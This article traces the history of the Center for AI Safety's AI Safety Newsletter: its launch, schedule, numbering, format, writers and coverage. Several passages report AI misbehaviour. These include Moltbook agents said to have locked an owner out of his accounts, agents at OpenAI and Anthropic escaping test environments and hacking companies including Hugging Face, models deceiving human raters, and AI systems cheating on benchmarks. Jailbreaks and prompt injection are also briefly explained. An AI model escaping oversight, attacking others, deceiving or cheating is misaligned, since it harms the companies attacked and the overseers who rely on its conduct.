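# The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter: launch, publication history and format

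## What is the AI Safety Newsletter, and how did it begin?

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free email publication about artificial intelligence and its risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the first issue on 10 April 2023 and issue #86 on 24 November 2026. CAIS uses Substack, which posts each issue on the web and emails it to subscribers. Donors fund the work, so the newsletter has no paywall or advertising, according to CAIS's *CAIS Publications*.

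CAIS writes the newsletter for people outside the field. The welcome line in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1* (2023) ended with "No technical background required", and the same line was still on the front page of the *AI Safety Newsletter* for issue #84 in October 2026. *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* (Lizka, 2023) placed it among the general-audience newsletters, apart from the "more in-the-weeds" ones. Its blurb for the newsletter is CAIS's own advertising copy, so the list is better evidence of how CAIS presented the newsletter than of how easily a newcomer could read it.

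The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research, advocacy and field-building, which means drawing new researchers into AI safety and supporting them. For example, it has an introductory course in machine-learning safety and a computing cluster. On the podcast page for its *AI Safety Newsletter*, CAIS says that AI could greatly benefit the world if people can develop and use it safely, but that many basic safety problems remain open. It describes its mission as reducing "societal-scale risks", partly by advocating for safety standards. CAIS therefore takes part in the debates its newsletter reports on. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks directed CAIS when the newsletter began.

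### Spring 2023

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave the general public easy access to a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions, write essays and produce computer code. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Just over a week later, it announced plugins, which let ChatGPT operate other software, including a user's email. In *AI #5* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sarcastically called this a "safe, deliberate pace". Wired covered the plugins on 28 March in *Now that chat GPT is plugged in, things could get weird* (Johnson, 2023), which CAIS lists in its newsroom.

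The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, then published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A link to the letter in the Effective Altruism Forum's collection *Public communication on AI safety* is dated 29 March. More than 2,000 people signed within weeks, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* (2023) discounted Musk's views on the matter but came to agree with the signatories, because AI seemed to be changing faster than people could take in.

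The polling firm YouGov surveyed 20,810 American adults about AI. About 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. When the pollsters told people that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter asking for a six-month pause, 69% supported one.

### The first issue

CAIS published issue #1 less than two weeks after the letter. It held three stories and, unlike later issues, no roundup of links.

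In the lead story, the writers stated that the public, AI researchers and AI companies were each worried about AI, and gave evidence for each group. For the public, they cited YouGov's 46% and a Monmouth University poll in which 55% supported a federal agency to govern AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs and medical devices. For researchers, they cited a 2022 survey of published AI researchers, in which 48% of those who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10% or higher. For the companies, they quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". They also quoted Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and a statement from Anthropic that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless.

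CAIS cited real survey figures but left out some of their context. It wrote that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI "will cause" the end of the human race, but YouGov had counted people who were at least somewhat concerned about the possibility. CAIS gave no sample size or response rate for the survey of researchers. It summarized that survey with an analogy from an NBC interview, in which you are about to board an airplane and half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone. The analogy is memorable but a little loose, because the 48% were a share of the researchers who chose to answer, and those researchers had published on AI but had not necessarily built GPT-4.

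The story ended with the issue's only line marked "Takeaway". In it, CAIS wrote that the public, experts and the heads of the leading laboratories were worried, and that many were calling for regulation. The claim about regulation went further than the story, in which the only such call came from the Monmouth poll. None of the researchers or executives CAIS quoted asked for regulation.

The second story made a longer argument about the risks of plugins. Language models had until then produced only text, so a person had to act on whatever they wrote. Plugins removed the need for that person. GPT-4 could already supply information on making bombs and biological weapons, and users knew how to get round its refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its training. The writers argued that a model with dangerous knowledge might now carry out actions by itself. They added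 that other developers could connect models with fewer safeguards to the same tools, and named GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan. They also worried about the precedent, because plugins moved away from a well-known proposal to control advanced AI by keeping it in a "box" from which only text could come out.

The first issue then turned to the companies. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, a service that let it act on more than 5,000 apps. CAIS thought it likely that OpenAI had put pressure on Anthropic to follow. The timing fits that view, but CAIS offered no other evidence for it, and Anthropic may well have been preparing the connection before OpenAI's announcement. CAIS had better support in a tweet by Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's alignment team, from the week before the plugins came out. Issue #9 later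 summarized the tweet as a warning against "scrambling to integrate LLMs everywhere". The first issue did not describe the safeguards that OpenAI had put around plugins or explain why people might want plugins.

The jobs story was mostly a summary of one paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, whose title plays on the economists' term "general purpose technology", meaning something like electricity that changes work across the whole economy. CAIS reported these estimates from it:

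- 80% of American workers could use large language models for at least a tenth of their tasks.
- Educated, high-income workers would see the largest effects, whereas earlier automation had mainly reached low- and middle-income jobs.
- Only 3% of occupations had no exposure at all, mechanics, cafeteria attendants and athletes among them.
- Tools such as plugins would raise the share of potentially exposed jobs from 14% to 46%.

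The last estimate tied the story to the previous one, since most of the economic effect would come from models that could act. The writers were fairly careful to explain that the paper measured what the technology could do, not whether anyone would or should use it that way, and they noted that J.P. Morgan, New York City's public schools and Italy had all banned ChatGPT. Their argument was weaker at the end. The paper's researchers had used GPT-4 to label which tasks a machine could take over, and CAIS moved straight from this to AI automating its own development while people drop out of the process, which is very different from labeling job tasks for an economics paper.

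### Why a second newsletter?

CAIS already published the ML Safety Newsletter, which covers technical research on machine learning (ML) safety, when it launched the AI Safety Newsletter. At the end of the new newsletter's issue #1, CAIS referred readers who wanted more to the older one. According to the dates in the Effective Altruism Forum's collection *Newsletters*, the ninth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter appeared on 11 April 2023, one day after the launch.

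That ninth issue, the Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter* #9 (2023), comes closest to giving a reason for the launch. CAIS told its technical readers that the new newsletter was more frequent, covered developments beyond technical papers and was meant for a broader audience. It was indeed more frequent, coming out roughly weekly and reaching #21 by the time the tenth *ML Safety Newsletter* appeared in September.

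The motive for starting the newsletter in April 2023 has to be inferred from its timing and content. Most likely, many people had begun asking questions about AI risk in the preceding months, and a digest of machine-learning papers was no use to them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* (2023), whose forum copy dates from 18 April, supports this explanation. It says that worries which had for years belonged mainly to researchers and other specialists had spread widely in "just the last few months", and expresses hope that the attention would lead to more safety research, limits on competition and "regulations with teeth". An advocacy organisation that hopes for regulation has an obvious interest in reaching the public while it is paying attention, though CAIS did not give that as its reason.

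Both newsletters covered language models' access to outside software that week, and the differences show what CAIS thought a broader audience needed. The ML Safety Newsletter had one paragraph on a paper that catalogued what attackers could do to such software, from "prompt injections" on public websites (instructions planted in a text so that a model will read and obey them) to the theft of private data through "side channels", or indirect leaks. CAIS explained neither term to its technical readers. The story for general readers was more than three times as long and used neither term. It was about what two companies had done and whether competition had pushed them into it.

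A second overlap shows almost word by word how technical language was adapted for general readers. Both newsletters covered MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark (a standard test) that measures deception, power-seeking and other bad conduct by AI systems playing text-based games. The technical version said that models "trained with next-token prediction" may pick up toxic language, and that agents "trained with goal optimization" may similarly turn Machiavellian. Issue #2 of the AI Safety Newsletter changed the first phrase to "trained to mimic human writings" and the second to "trained to optimize goals", with little loss of meaning. But it left out that the researchers had steered their agents towards better behaviour with an artificial conscience and ethical prompts, which the technical version reported. It said only that research on the problem was "still in its infancy", a gloomier summary of the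 same work.

The two newsletters differed little in how they covered the third shared subject, Hendrycks's paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The paper argues that competition among companies and armies will favour AI systems that automate human roles, deceive and gain power, much as evolution favours selfish traits, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. The ML Safety Newsletter gave it a paragraph and contrasted it with other accounts of AI risk, which tend to imagine one system seeking power. This contrast is useful to readers who know those accounts. Issue #2 of the AI Safety Newsletter reproduced the whole abstract and briefly explained that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, although ants show that it can also produce cooperation. Neither newsletter included an objection to the argument.

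Other parts of the ML Safety Newsletter required much more technical knowledge. Its opening item described a method that "fits an affine transformation to the outputs of intermediate Transformer hidden layers", which readers could follow only if they already knew nearly every term. The new newsletter contains nothing like this, although CAIS did not quite keep its promise about technical background at first. Issue #1 uses the abbreviation LLM one story before spelling it out and does not explain what GPT-4chan is.

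### Issue #9 and the statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* (2023), published on 6 June, eight weeks after the launch, explained ideas more patiently than earlier issues had. It returned to natural selection and built the idea up from three conditions taken from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fitter ones spread more. Its example was the algorithms that choose posts on social media, where each generation holds people's attention better than the last. It also returned to the plugins, this time as an example of companies racing when they would all be better off going slowly.

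Another story compared AI with the brain. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, close to the number Google had used to train its PaLM model. CAIS also wrote that the brain has 100 trillion connections, "about 1000 times more" than the largest models, but it mistakenly gave those models "hundreds of millions" of parameters (the adjustable connections in an artificial network) instead of the roughly hundred billion that this ratio requires.

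The lead story was a one-sentence statement that CAIS itself had released on 30 May, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Issue #8 went up on the forum less than three hours after the statement, according to the dates in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) series there, and its title did not mention the statement, so the news led the following week's issue instead. The writers made clear that CAIS had written the statement. They reported hundreds of signatures from AI scientists and public figures in more than two dozen countries, and they called the coalition "historic".

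They quoted nobody who disagreed with the statement. They stressed that AI carried other risks, such as misinformation, bias and cyberattacks, and that some remedies would help against all of them. They gave the example of legal liability for developers, a proposal they took from the AI Now Institute, which had argued for it in an open letter. The rest of the story was about governments. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had shared the statement and replied that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier, but the administration's new research plan called for work on existential risk. CAIS did not claim that its statement had caused this change.

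## How often has it appeared, and how are the issues numbered?

The newsletter's first 86 issues span 1,324 days, an average of 15.6 days between issues. It was weekly for its first four months, came out about every three weeks in 2024, and has appeared every second Tuesday since July 2026.

| Year | Issues | Count | Days from first to last issue | Mean interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from 10 April) | #1–#28 | 28 | 255 | 9.4 days |
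| 2024 | #29–#45 | 17 | 350 | 21.9 days |
| 2025 | #46–#67 | 22 | 328 | 15.6 days |
| 2026 (to 24 November) | #68–#86 | 19 | 295 | 16.4 days |

The mean interval is the number of days from a year's first issue to its last, divided by one less than the number of issues. For 2024, that is 350 days divided by 16. This excludes the New Year breaks, which lasted about 14 days in 2023–24, 35 in 2024–25 and 47 in 2025–26.

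Some of the dates are more reliable than others. For most of the first 33 issues, the dates are from copies that the Center for AI Safety posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a few of which went up a day or two late. Dates for #61 to #68 come from the podcast feed, and those for #70 to #86 come from Substack. Dates for #69 and most of the issues from #36 to #60 come from the Center for AI Safety's sitemap, a file that lists a website's pages for search engines.

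A sitemap gives the date of the last change to a page, which can be long after publication. For example, 31 of the first 35 issues are dated 3 March 2025 in the sitemap, nearly two years after the newsletter began. An issue cannot have come out after its last change, so the sitemap still gives the latest possible publication date. It is also usually right for recent issues. Of the eleven issues from #61 to #72 with a known publication date, eight have the same date in the sitemap. The sitemap date is a day late for #67, four days late for #71 and a month late for #68.

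Errors of this size hardly affect the yearly averages, which depend only on the dates of the first and last issues. If #45 came out three days before its sitemap date of 19 December 2024, the average for that year would fall from 21.9 days to 21.7.

### 2023: from weekly to fortnightly

CAIS kept closely to its weekly schedule at first. Issue #18 came out on 8 August, 120 days after the first, for an average of 7.1 days between issues, and #19 followed on 15 August. Nearly all of these issues came out on a Tuesday. One exception was #13, on Wednesday 5 July, presumably because Tuesday was Independence Day.

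CAIS then skipped a week and published #20 on 29 August. Issue #21 followed a week later, on 5 September, and the next five issues came 13 to 15 days apart. Issue #27 came 22 days after #26. The last issue of the year, #28, reviewed CAIS's work. Its forum copy is dated 23 December, but the sitemap shows that it was out by the 21st. The average gap from #19 to #28 was 14.2 days.

The issues did not get longer to make up for the lower frequency. The forum's estimated reading times average 5.8 minutes for the weekly issues it has in full and 5.6 minutes for #22 to #28, so readers got about half as much newsletter per week in the autumn as in the spring. The first five issues of 2024 were somewhat longer, at 7 minutes, but they came out more than three weeks apart.

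### 2024 and 2025

CAIS published the newsletter least often in 2024. Issue #33 came out on about 12 April, five weeks after #32, and the next three issues followed within 48 days. From the end of May to mid-November, CAIS published an issue roughly every three weeks, with gaps of 19 to 27 days.

In 2025 it published more often but less evenly. There were two runs of weekly issues in the spring:

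- #51, #52 and #53 came out on 15, 22 and 29 April.
- #54, #55 and #56 came out on 13, 20 and 28 May.

These six issues span 43 days, compared with 102 days for the previous six. The dates come from the sitemap, but they are probably the real publication dates, because five are Tuesdays and the sixth is the Wednesday after Memorial Day weekend. Later corrections would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

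After #56, the gaps went back to between 12 and 20 days for the summer, but they were longer in the autumn. According to the Center for AI Safety's podcast feed, #63 came out on 24 September, 28 days after #62, and #66 came out on 2 December, 34 days after #65.

### 2026: a long gap, then every second Tuesday

The newsletter's longest gap was the 47 days between #67, on 17 December 2025, and #68, on 2 February 2026. Issue #69 followed more than five weeks later, on about 13 March. That date comes from the sitemap and may be a few days later than the actual publication date. The audio version of #68 runs just over 15 minutes, compared with just under 12 for #67, so the extra length made up for little of the gap.

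The newsletter came out more often in the spring. The Center for AI Safety's Substack feed lists #70 on 24 March, #71 on 10 April, #72 on 1 May, #73 on 21 May and #74 on 3 June. Issue #75 followed on 17 June and #76 on 6 July. These seven issues appeared 13 to 21 days apart, and their publication dates included all five weekdays.

That changed with #77 on 21 July. The Center for AI Safety's Substack archive lists ten issues from that date to 24 November, when #86 came out, one every second Tuesday. This is the steadiest stretch since the weekly issues of 2023. If CAIS keeps to this schedule, #87 will come out on 8 December 2026.

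Readers who rely on the newsletter for news will notice the difference. On 10 April 2026, the day #71 came out, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The newsletter covered the attack three weeks later, in #72. A fixed fortnightly schedule limits such delays to about two weeks, but CAIS no longer seems to move issues to suit the news. Its issue on the American midterm elections came out on 10 November, a week after the vote.

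### Did CAIS explain the changes?

CAIS does not appear to have explained any of these changes of pace. Issues #70 to #74, published as the pace picked up after the winter gap, do not discuss how often the newsletter comes out or announce the fortnightly schedule that began in July.

A staff shortage may have led CAIS to publish less often. In #63 the newsletter's writer announced a coming departure, and CAIS advertised for a new writer that autumn and for an editor in #68 and #70. But the 28-day gap before #63 came before the announcement, and CAIS had published even less often in 2024. The slowdown of 2023 is even harder to explain. CAIS may simply have decided that a weekly newsletter was too much work, or too much for readers.

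CAIS has also been slow to update its descriptions of the newsletter. It still describes it as "a weekly newsletter" on its page on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. The newsletter was weekly until August 2023, and since then has been weekly only for a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

### Numbering

The issues are numbered from #1 to #86 without a gap, and special editions such as the yearly reviews are part of the same series, so there are 86 issues in total. The yearly lists of titles on Substack are consistent with this. The Center for AI Safety's list for 2023 has 28 titles, and its *Sitemap* (2026) has 18 up to #85, which #86 brings to 19. However, anyone counting from the podcast or from web addresses will find several irregularities.

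The most confusing numbering inconsistency is in the podcast feed, which has two issues called #63. The first, from 24 September 2025, is about a California bill on AI safety. The second, from 16 October, is about a proposed definition of artificial general intelligence and a Senate bill on liability for harm caused by AI. The next episode is #65, but no issue is missing, because the second #63 is now titled *AI Safety Newsletter #64* on Substack and *AISN #64* on LessWrong. Most likely CAIS published it as #63 and corrected the title after the podcast had picked up the original. Its Substack address still contains "63".

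Issue #36 has a similar problem, because its web address contains "35", as does the address of #35 itself. Issues #22 ("The Landscape of US AI Legislation") and #26 ("National Institutions for AI Safety") have no number in their Substack titles, but their copies on the Effective Altruism Forum are numbered, and both fit the sequence by date. The address of #53 also lacks a number, and #66 has its number twice, in the address and in the podcast title.

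These look like editing mistakes. CAIS may write each issue over a copy of the last, which would explain how an old number could be left in. The introduction to #74 is some evidence for this. It listed the three subjects of #73, including the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, with the first two swapped. The main stories in #74 were actually the Pope's encyclical on AI, a CAIS paper on AI systems that betray their users, and a mathematical result from OpenAI.

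The name before the number has also varied. On Substack, CAIS used "AI Safety Newsletter" for most of 2023, switched to "AISN" for #27 and #28, and was using the full name again for #68 to #70 in early 2026. Every issue since #71 has used "AISN". On the Effective Altruism Forum, the short form was already in use for #9 in June 2023, so the same issue can have a different title on each site.

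## What does an issue contain, and how has the format changed?

A typical issue has one to four main stories followed by a roundup of shorter items. CAIS adopted this structure in #4, three weeks after the launch, and was still using it in February 2026. The titles, the roundup and the choice of subjects have changed much more.

### The parts of an issue

Issue #68, *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior*, has the standard layout. Its subtitle starts with "Plus" and names the other two main stories. The text opens with the welcome line, almost unchanged since issue #1, and a one-sentence summary beginning "In this edition". Links to the podcast and a job advertisement come next, followed by the three main stories, a roundup headed "In Other News", and a last line of links to the Center for AI Safety's other projects.

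CAIS took a while to settle on a format for the opening summary. It opened #26, in November 2023, with a numbered list of "key stories", and did something similar in #31 and #33. Most of the 2024 issues began with the first story, without a summary. By #56, in May 2025, CAIS was introducing the summary with "In this edition", and it still did so in #86.

The podcast's episode notes list the headings in each issue with their start times, which makes it possible to count the stories. The counts below treat each item with its own heading as a main story and exclude the roundup and subheadings within a story. The 25 of the first 26 issues that have notes (all but #22) contained 73 main stories, or almost three per issue. Sixteen of the 25 had exactly three. The highest count in the notes for 2024 is five, in #33, though one of those was a half-minute notice about a prize competition.

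Issues had fewer stories in 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's podcast feed, the ten issues from #56 to #65 averaged 1.9 main stories. Three of them had only one: #57 on a New York bill to regulate the most advanced AI, #61 on the release of GPT-5, and #63 on a similar bill in California. The GPT-5 story ran for six minutes in audio. Issues #66, #67 and #68 each had three stories again.

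### How a main story is built

Each main story has a heading, then a sentence or two of news, then several paragraphs that each open with a bold sentence giving the paragraph's point. Issue #74, for example, covered Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter on Church teaching. According to the bold sentences, the Pope raised unemployment and relationships with AI but did not explicitly mention extinction, the Church's dealings with technology companies had drawn criticism, and AI may have helped to write the letter, which might contradict his own advice. The bold text alone gives a fair summary of the story. Issue #1 already had short openers of this kind, such as "The American public is worried."

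The openers do not always work so well. Some in #68 only name a topic, such as "How Moltbook works" and "Emergent risks". Moltbook is a social network where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) write the posts and people may only watch. The Center for AI Safety used one opener to state without qualification that the posts "reveal troubling agent behaviors". It then listed several examples, including an agent that had allegedly locked its owner out of all accounts until someone unplugged it. The Center gave the main reason for doubt later, under the vague label "The challenge of attribution", where it said that pranksters, or owners telling their agents what to write, may have been behind some of the posts. A skimming reader would take in the alarming claim and probably miss the doubt. In a comment below the issue, one reader asked whether there was convincing evidence that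 the lockout had happened.

The stories also vary in how much they explain. In #68, CAIS reported that a researcher had used GPT-5.2 Pro to settle a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It described the problem as whether "a certain mathematical pattern" would repeat forever, which needs no technical background but doesn't tell the reader what the pattern was. The mathematics story in #74 was just as easy to read but explained its problem much better, describing it as how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart.

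In late 2026 the stories tend to open with a dated event. The first sentence of *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), for example, gives the day the researcher announced the resignation. In 2023, CAIS sometimes began with background instead. Its lead story in #26, *National Institutions for AI Safety*, opened with the Collingridge dilemma: governments need time to learn about a new technology before they regulate it, but by then the technology may have spread too far to control easily. This gave readers a reason to care about the news in the second paragraph, which was that Britain, the United States and Singapore had set up bodies to study AI risks.

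Stories now often pick up from earlier issues. The mathematics story in #74 began by recalling the one in #68 and noted that the earlier problems had been fairly obscure. In #79, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) returned to the main story of #78, about AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked other companies.

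### The roundup

The first three issues had no roundup of links. The first roundup appeared in #4, on 2 May 2023, under the heading "Assorted Links", which the Center for AI Safety shortened to "Links" in #6. The roundup then became a regular feature, although the podcast notes list none for #14 and #15, or for #41 and #43 in 2024. The heading was still "Links" in #44, on 19 November 2024.

The earliest confirmed use of the heading "In Other News" is in #57, on 17 June 2025, so CAIS changed the heading at some point in the preceding seven months. Issue #56 had no roundup, according to its podcast notes. Subheadings first appear in the notes for #66, in December 2025, where CAIS sorted the items under Government, Industry and Civil Society. It used the same three subheadings in #67, in a different order, and in #68.

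The new name suits what the roundup had become. In #26, many of the 19 items pointed to something people working on AI safety might use, such as a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, a literature review on AI governance, a call for research proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy, and job openings at Scale AI. Some items were only labels, such as "A profile of Ilya Sutskever". The 20 items in #68 were all full sentences, and most were news that readers could understand without following the link.

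Some items in #68 have little to do with safety, such as a rumoured stock-market listing for OpenAI, a change in management style at Microsoft, and weather models that use less computing power. The sorting is also rather loose. The Civil Society section includes US Air Force tests of AI combat planning, a Chinese prototype of a chip-making machine, and remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

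The roundup in #68 was unusually long. It took a little over four of the audio version's 15 minutes (10:41 to 14:52), compared with roughly one to three minutes in issues #57 to #67. It is unclear whether CAIS has kept the roundup since #68, the latest issue confirmed to have one. The summaries at the top of later issues mention only the main stories, but so did the summary in #68.

### Titles

On Substack, 24 of the 28 issues from 2023 are titled only by number, according to the Center for AI Safety's list for that year. The podcast used longer titles that listed the subjects, such as "Statement on Extinction Risks, Competitive Pressures, and When Will AI Reach Human-Level?" for #9.

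CAIS gave #22 a headline in place of a number, and has used headlines regularly since #26. In #26, it named one story in the title and put the others in a subtitle that began with "Also". From #38, in July 2024, to #44, the subtitles all began with "Plus". CAIS probably switched to headlines because a headline, unlike a number, gives someone looking through an inbox a reason to open the email.

CAIS departed from this pattern for a time. It put two subjects into the title of #65 and three into those of #66 and #67, and it joined two with an ampersand in several titles in the first half of 2026. From #77 (July) onward, its Substack archive shows a single headline for each issue, with the remaining subjects in an "Also" subtitle. The exception is #84, which has no subtitle of its own.

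Issue titles now read more like newspaper headlines. Early titles named topics, whereas most recent ones have a verb and report an event, for example "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic" (#78).

### Special editions and lessons

CAIS has occasionally devoted an issue to one subject. Issue #11, in June 2023, summarised CAIS's own paper on catastrophic AI risks. It covered malicious use, competition between developers, safety failures inside organisations, and the difficulty of controlling AI, and ended with some hopes for the future. The issue still included a roundup. Issue #22, also in 2023, surveyed American legislation on AI.

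The last issues of 2023 and 2024, #28 and #45, reviewed CAIS's work over the year and contained little news. Both December 2025 issues carried ordinary news instead of a review.

In 2024, CAIS also tried teaching. Several issues that year included an introduction to a whole field next to the news:

- #36 gave an overview of catastrophic risks, under the heading "Chapter 1".
- #39 introduced safety engineering, the study of how to keep dangerous systems from failing.
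- #41 introduced machine ethics, which is about getting AI systems to act ethically.
- #42 summarised AI governance.
- #44 introduced complex systems, whose behaviour is hard to predict from their parts.

The words "Chapter 1" suggest that these items came from a textbook. CAIS had announced an online course on AI safety in #34, a month before the first of them appeared, so they probably also served to advertise it. They were substantial. The one on safety engineering took nearly four minutes of audio, and that issue had only one other main story, on what a Trump administration would mean for AI policy. Such an introduction stays useful for years, so it is an odd fit for a news email that most people read once. None of the issues from #56 to #68 has one.

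### Three issues compared

The table compares issues #26, #68 and #86. Each entry in the roundup list counts as one item, but the line of links to CAIS's own projects at the end does not count.

| | #26 (November 2023) | #68 (February 2026) | #86 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main stories | 3 | 3 | 3, going by its summary |
| Audio length | About 12 minutes | 15 minutes 22 seconds | 15 minutes 30 seconds |
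| Roundup | 19 items in one list | 20 items under three headings | Unconfirmed |
| Subjects | National AI safety institutes; the British AI summit; new models from xAI, OpenAI and a Chinese startup | A social network for AI agents; the Pentagon's AI strategy; AI solving open mathematical problems | Anthropic's stock-market launch and a statement against the company; lawsuits against AI companies; Jensen Huang's return as head of the chipmaker Nvidia |

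The number of stories is the same in all three, but the later issues are longer. Issues have also lengthened more generally. Audio episodes averaged about 11 minutes for the first 26 issues and 10 minutes for #57 to #67, while four issues from the second half of 2026 (#79, #81, #82 and #86) average just over 14 minutes. Audio length is only a rough measure of text length, since narrators differ in speed.

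The stories seem to have grown too. Those in #26 averaged about three minutes each. Issue #81 lasted nearly 15 minutes, and its summary named only two subjects, the resignation at Anthropic and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra. Even if the issue ended with a roundup as long as the one in #68, its two stories would average more than four and a half minutes each.

The subjects in issue #86 all concern companies. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) led with the largest stock-market launch on record and a statement, signed by more than 1,000 people, criticising the risks Anthropic was taking. The headline does not name the accuser, but the story makes clear that CAIS led the statement.

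### From explanations to incidents

The next table sorts every issue from 2023 and 2026 by the first subject in its title, as a simple test of whether the newsletter's subjects have changed. For most of 2023, the title used is the podcast title. The 2026 titles are those in the Center for AI Safety's sitemap, plus #86.

| First subject in the title | 2023 (28 issues) | 2026 (19 issues) |
|---|---|---|
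| Research, ideas or a type of risk | 12 | 1 |
| Governments and politics | 9 | 6 |
| Companies and their products | 3 | 4 |
| Incidents, attacks and AI misbehaviour | 0 | 6 |
| Public debate about AI | 3 | 2 |
| CAIS's own year | 1 | 0 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, #75 was about Anthropic releasing a model and the US government restricting it, and it counts here under companies. Moving a few such cases would not change the main result, that explanations of research and ideas now rarely lead an issue. In 2026, only #72 opened with one, on research into the wellbeing of AI systems.

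Politics has not taken their place, at least compared with 2023 as a whole. It came first in about a third of the issues in both years. The share of issues that opened with incidents rose the most, from none to almost a third, and the share that opened with companies rose somewhat.

The newsletter began moving away from explanations early. Eight of its first 13 issues led with an explanation of research, an idea or a type of risk, and only two led with government news. Of the other 15 issues in 2023, four led with an explanation and seven with government news. By then there was much more government action to report, including the White House's voluntary agreement with AI companies in July, its executive order in October and the British summit in November.

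The lead story in #18, typical of the earlier period, was about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. CAIS began with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and explained what OpenAI does with the clicks. It then described two weaknesses of the method, that people disagree about what a good answer is and that a capable model may learn to win approval by deceiving the person who rates it.

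The early issues used real events mainly to introduce a general subject. In #7, CAIS opened a story about disinformation with a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which had briefly pushed down the stock market. In #79, by contrast, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks covered an incident itself. They reported new details of what OpenAI's agents had done before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and described the demands in Congress for an investigation.

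This is probably due more to events than to editorial policy. In 2023, CAIS could mostly write about AI systems attacking companies only as a possibility, but by the summer of 2026 it had happened. Research still appears lower down in the newsletter. Issue #82, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), leads with diplomacy but also covers a new benchmark that measures how often AI models cheat on their tasks.

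## Who writes it, how does it cover CAIS's own work, and how does it reach readers?

The newsletter seems to have mostly had one main writer at a time, working with CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks. When it covers CAIS's own research, it names CAIS as the source but tends to leave out criticism. The newsletter had more than 23,000 email subscribers in May 2026, and CAIS also publishes it as a podcast.

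### The writers

The forum copies of #2 and #3 name Oliver Zhang, Akash Wasil, Aidan O'Gara and Hendrycks as writers. For #11 to #68, the names below come from the Center for AI Safety's podcast feed, which has an author field for each recording. From #74 onward, they come from the center's Substack feed and front page.

| Issues | Dates | Names in the credits |
|---|---|---|
| #11–#13 | June–July 2023 | Dan Hendrycks |
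| #26 | November 2023 | Aidan O'Gara |
| #34–#35 | May 2024 | Aidan O'Gara |
| #36–#37 | May–June 2024 | Corin Katzke |
| #38–#44 | July–November 2024 | Katzke and Hendrycks, with one or more of Alexa Pan, Julius Simonelli and Andrew Zeng |
| #46–#64 | January–October 2025 | Katzke and Hendrycks |
| #65 | October 2025 | Alice Blair and Hendrycks |
| #66–#68 | December 2025–February 2026 | Nick Stockton and Hendrycks |
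| #74 | June 2026 | Laura Hiscott |
| #75–#86 | June–November 2026 | Hiscott and Hendrycks, with Blair on #77 and #79 |

The other 20 issues between #11 and #68 credit only CAIS. They include nearly all the issues from the second half of 2023, so the credits are little help in identifying who did the work in that period. Up to #37, the feed never lists more than one name, and Hendrycks may well have worked on issues that list somebody else. From #38 on, Hendrycks is listed on every issue in the table except #74, for which the Substack feed has room for only one name.

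The credits don't show how much each person wrote, but Hendrycks probably wasn't writing most of the text by September 2025. In #63, published that month, Katzke announced plans to leave soon for law school and start a personal newsletter called *Conditionals*. The same note said that CAIS was hiring "a writer for the newsletter", and #64 repeated the advertisement three weeks later. Katzke and Hendrycks were the only people credited at that point, so CAIS was looking for a new writer even though Hendrycks was staying.

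Katzke's name is on 28 issues, almost a third of the total. The newsletter came out less often in the second half of 2024, when up to three other people shared the credit, than in 2025, when Katzke and Hendrycks were usually the only writers credited.

Blair's name appeared in the credits less than two weeks after #64, and Stockton's about five weeks after that. CAIS then advertised for an editor in #68, in February 2026. According to CAIS's Apple Podcasts page, the editor would find compelling stories and "shape how the world understands this fast-moving field". This suggests that CAIS wants the newsletter to influence opinion as well as inform people. Hiscott was writing the newsletter by June.

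### Reporting on itself

CAIS gives its own work a lot of space. Six of the first eight issues of 2025 had at least one main story about something CAIS had made or organised:

- #46 introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models that CAIS built with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. It also advertised CAIS's online course.
- #48 consisted of two CAIS papers and a note about job openings.
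- #49 led with *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper by Hendrycks and two co-authors.
- #51 led with the launch of AI Frontiers, CAIS's publication for expert commentary.
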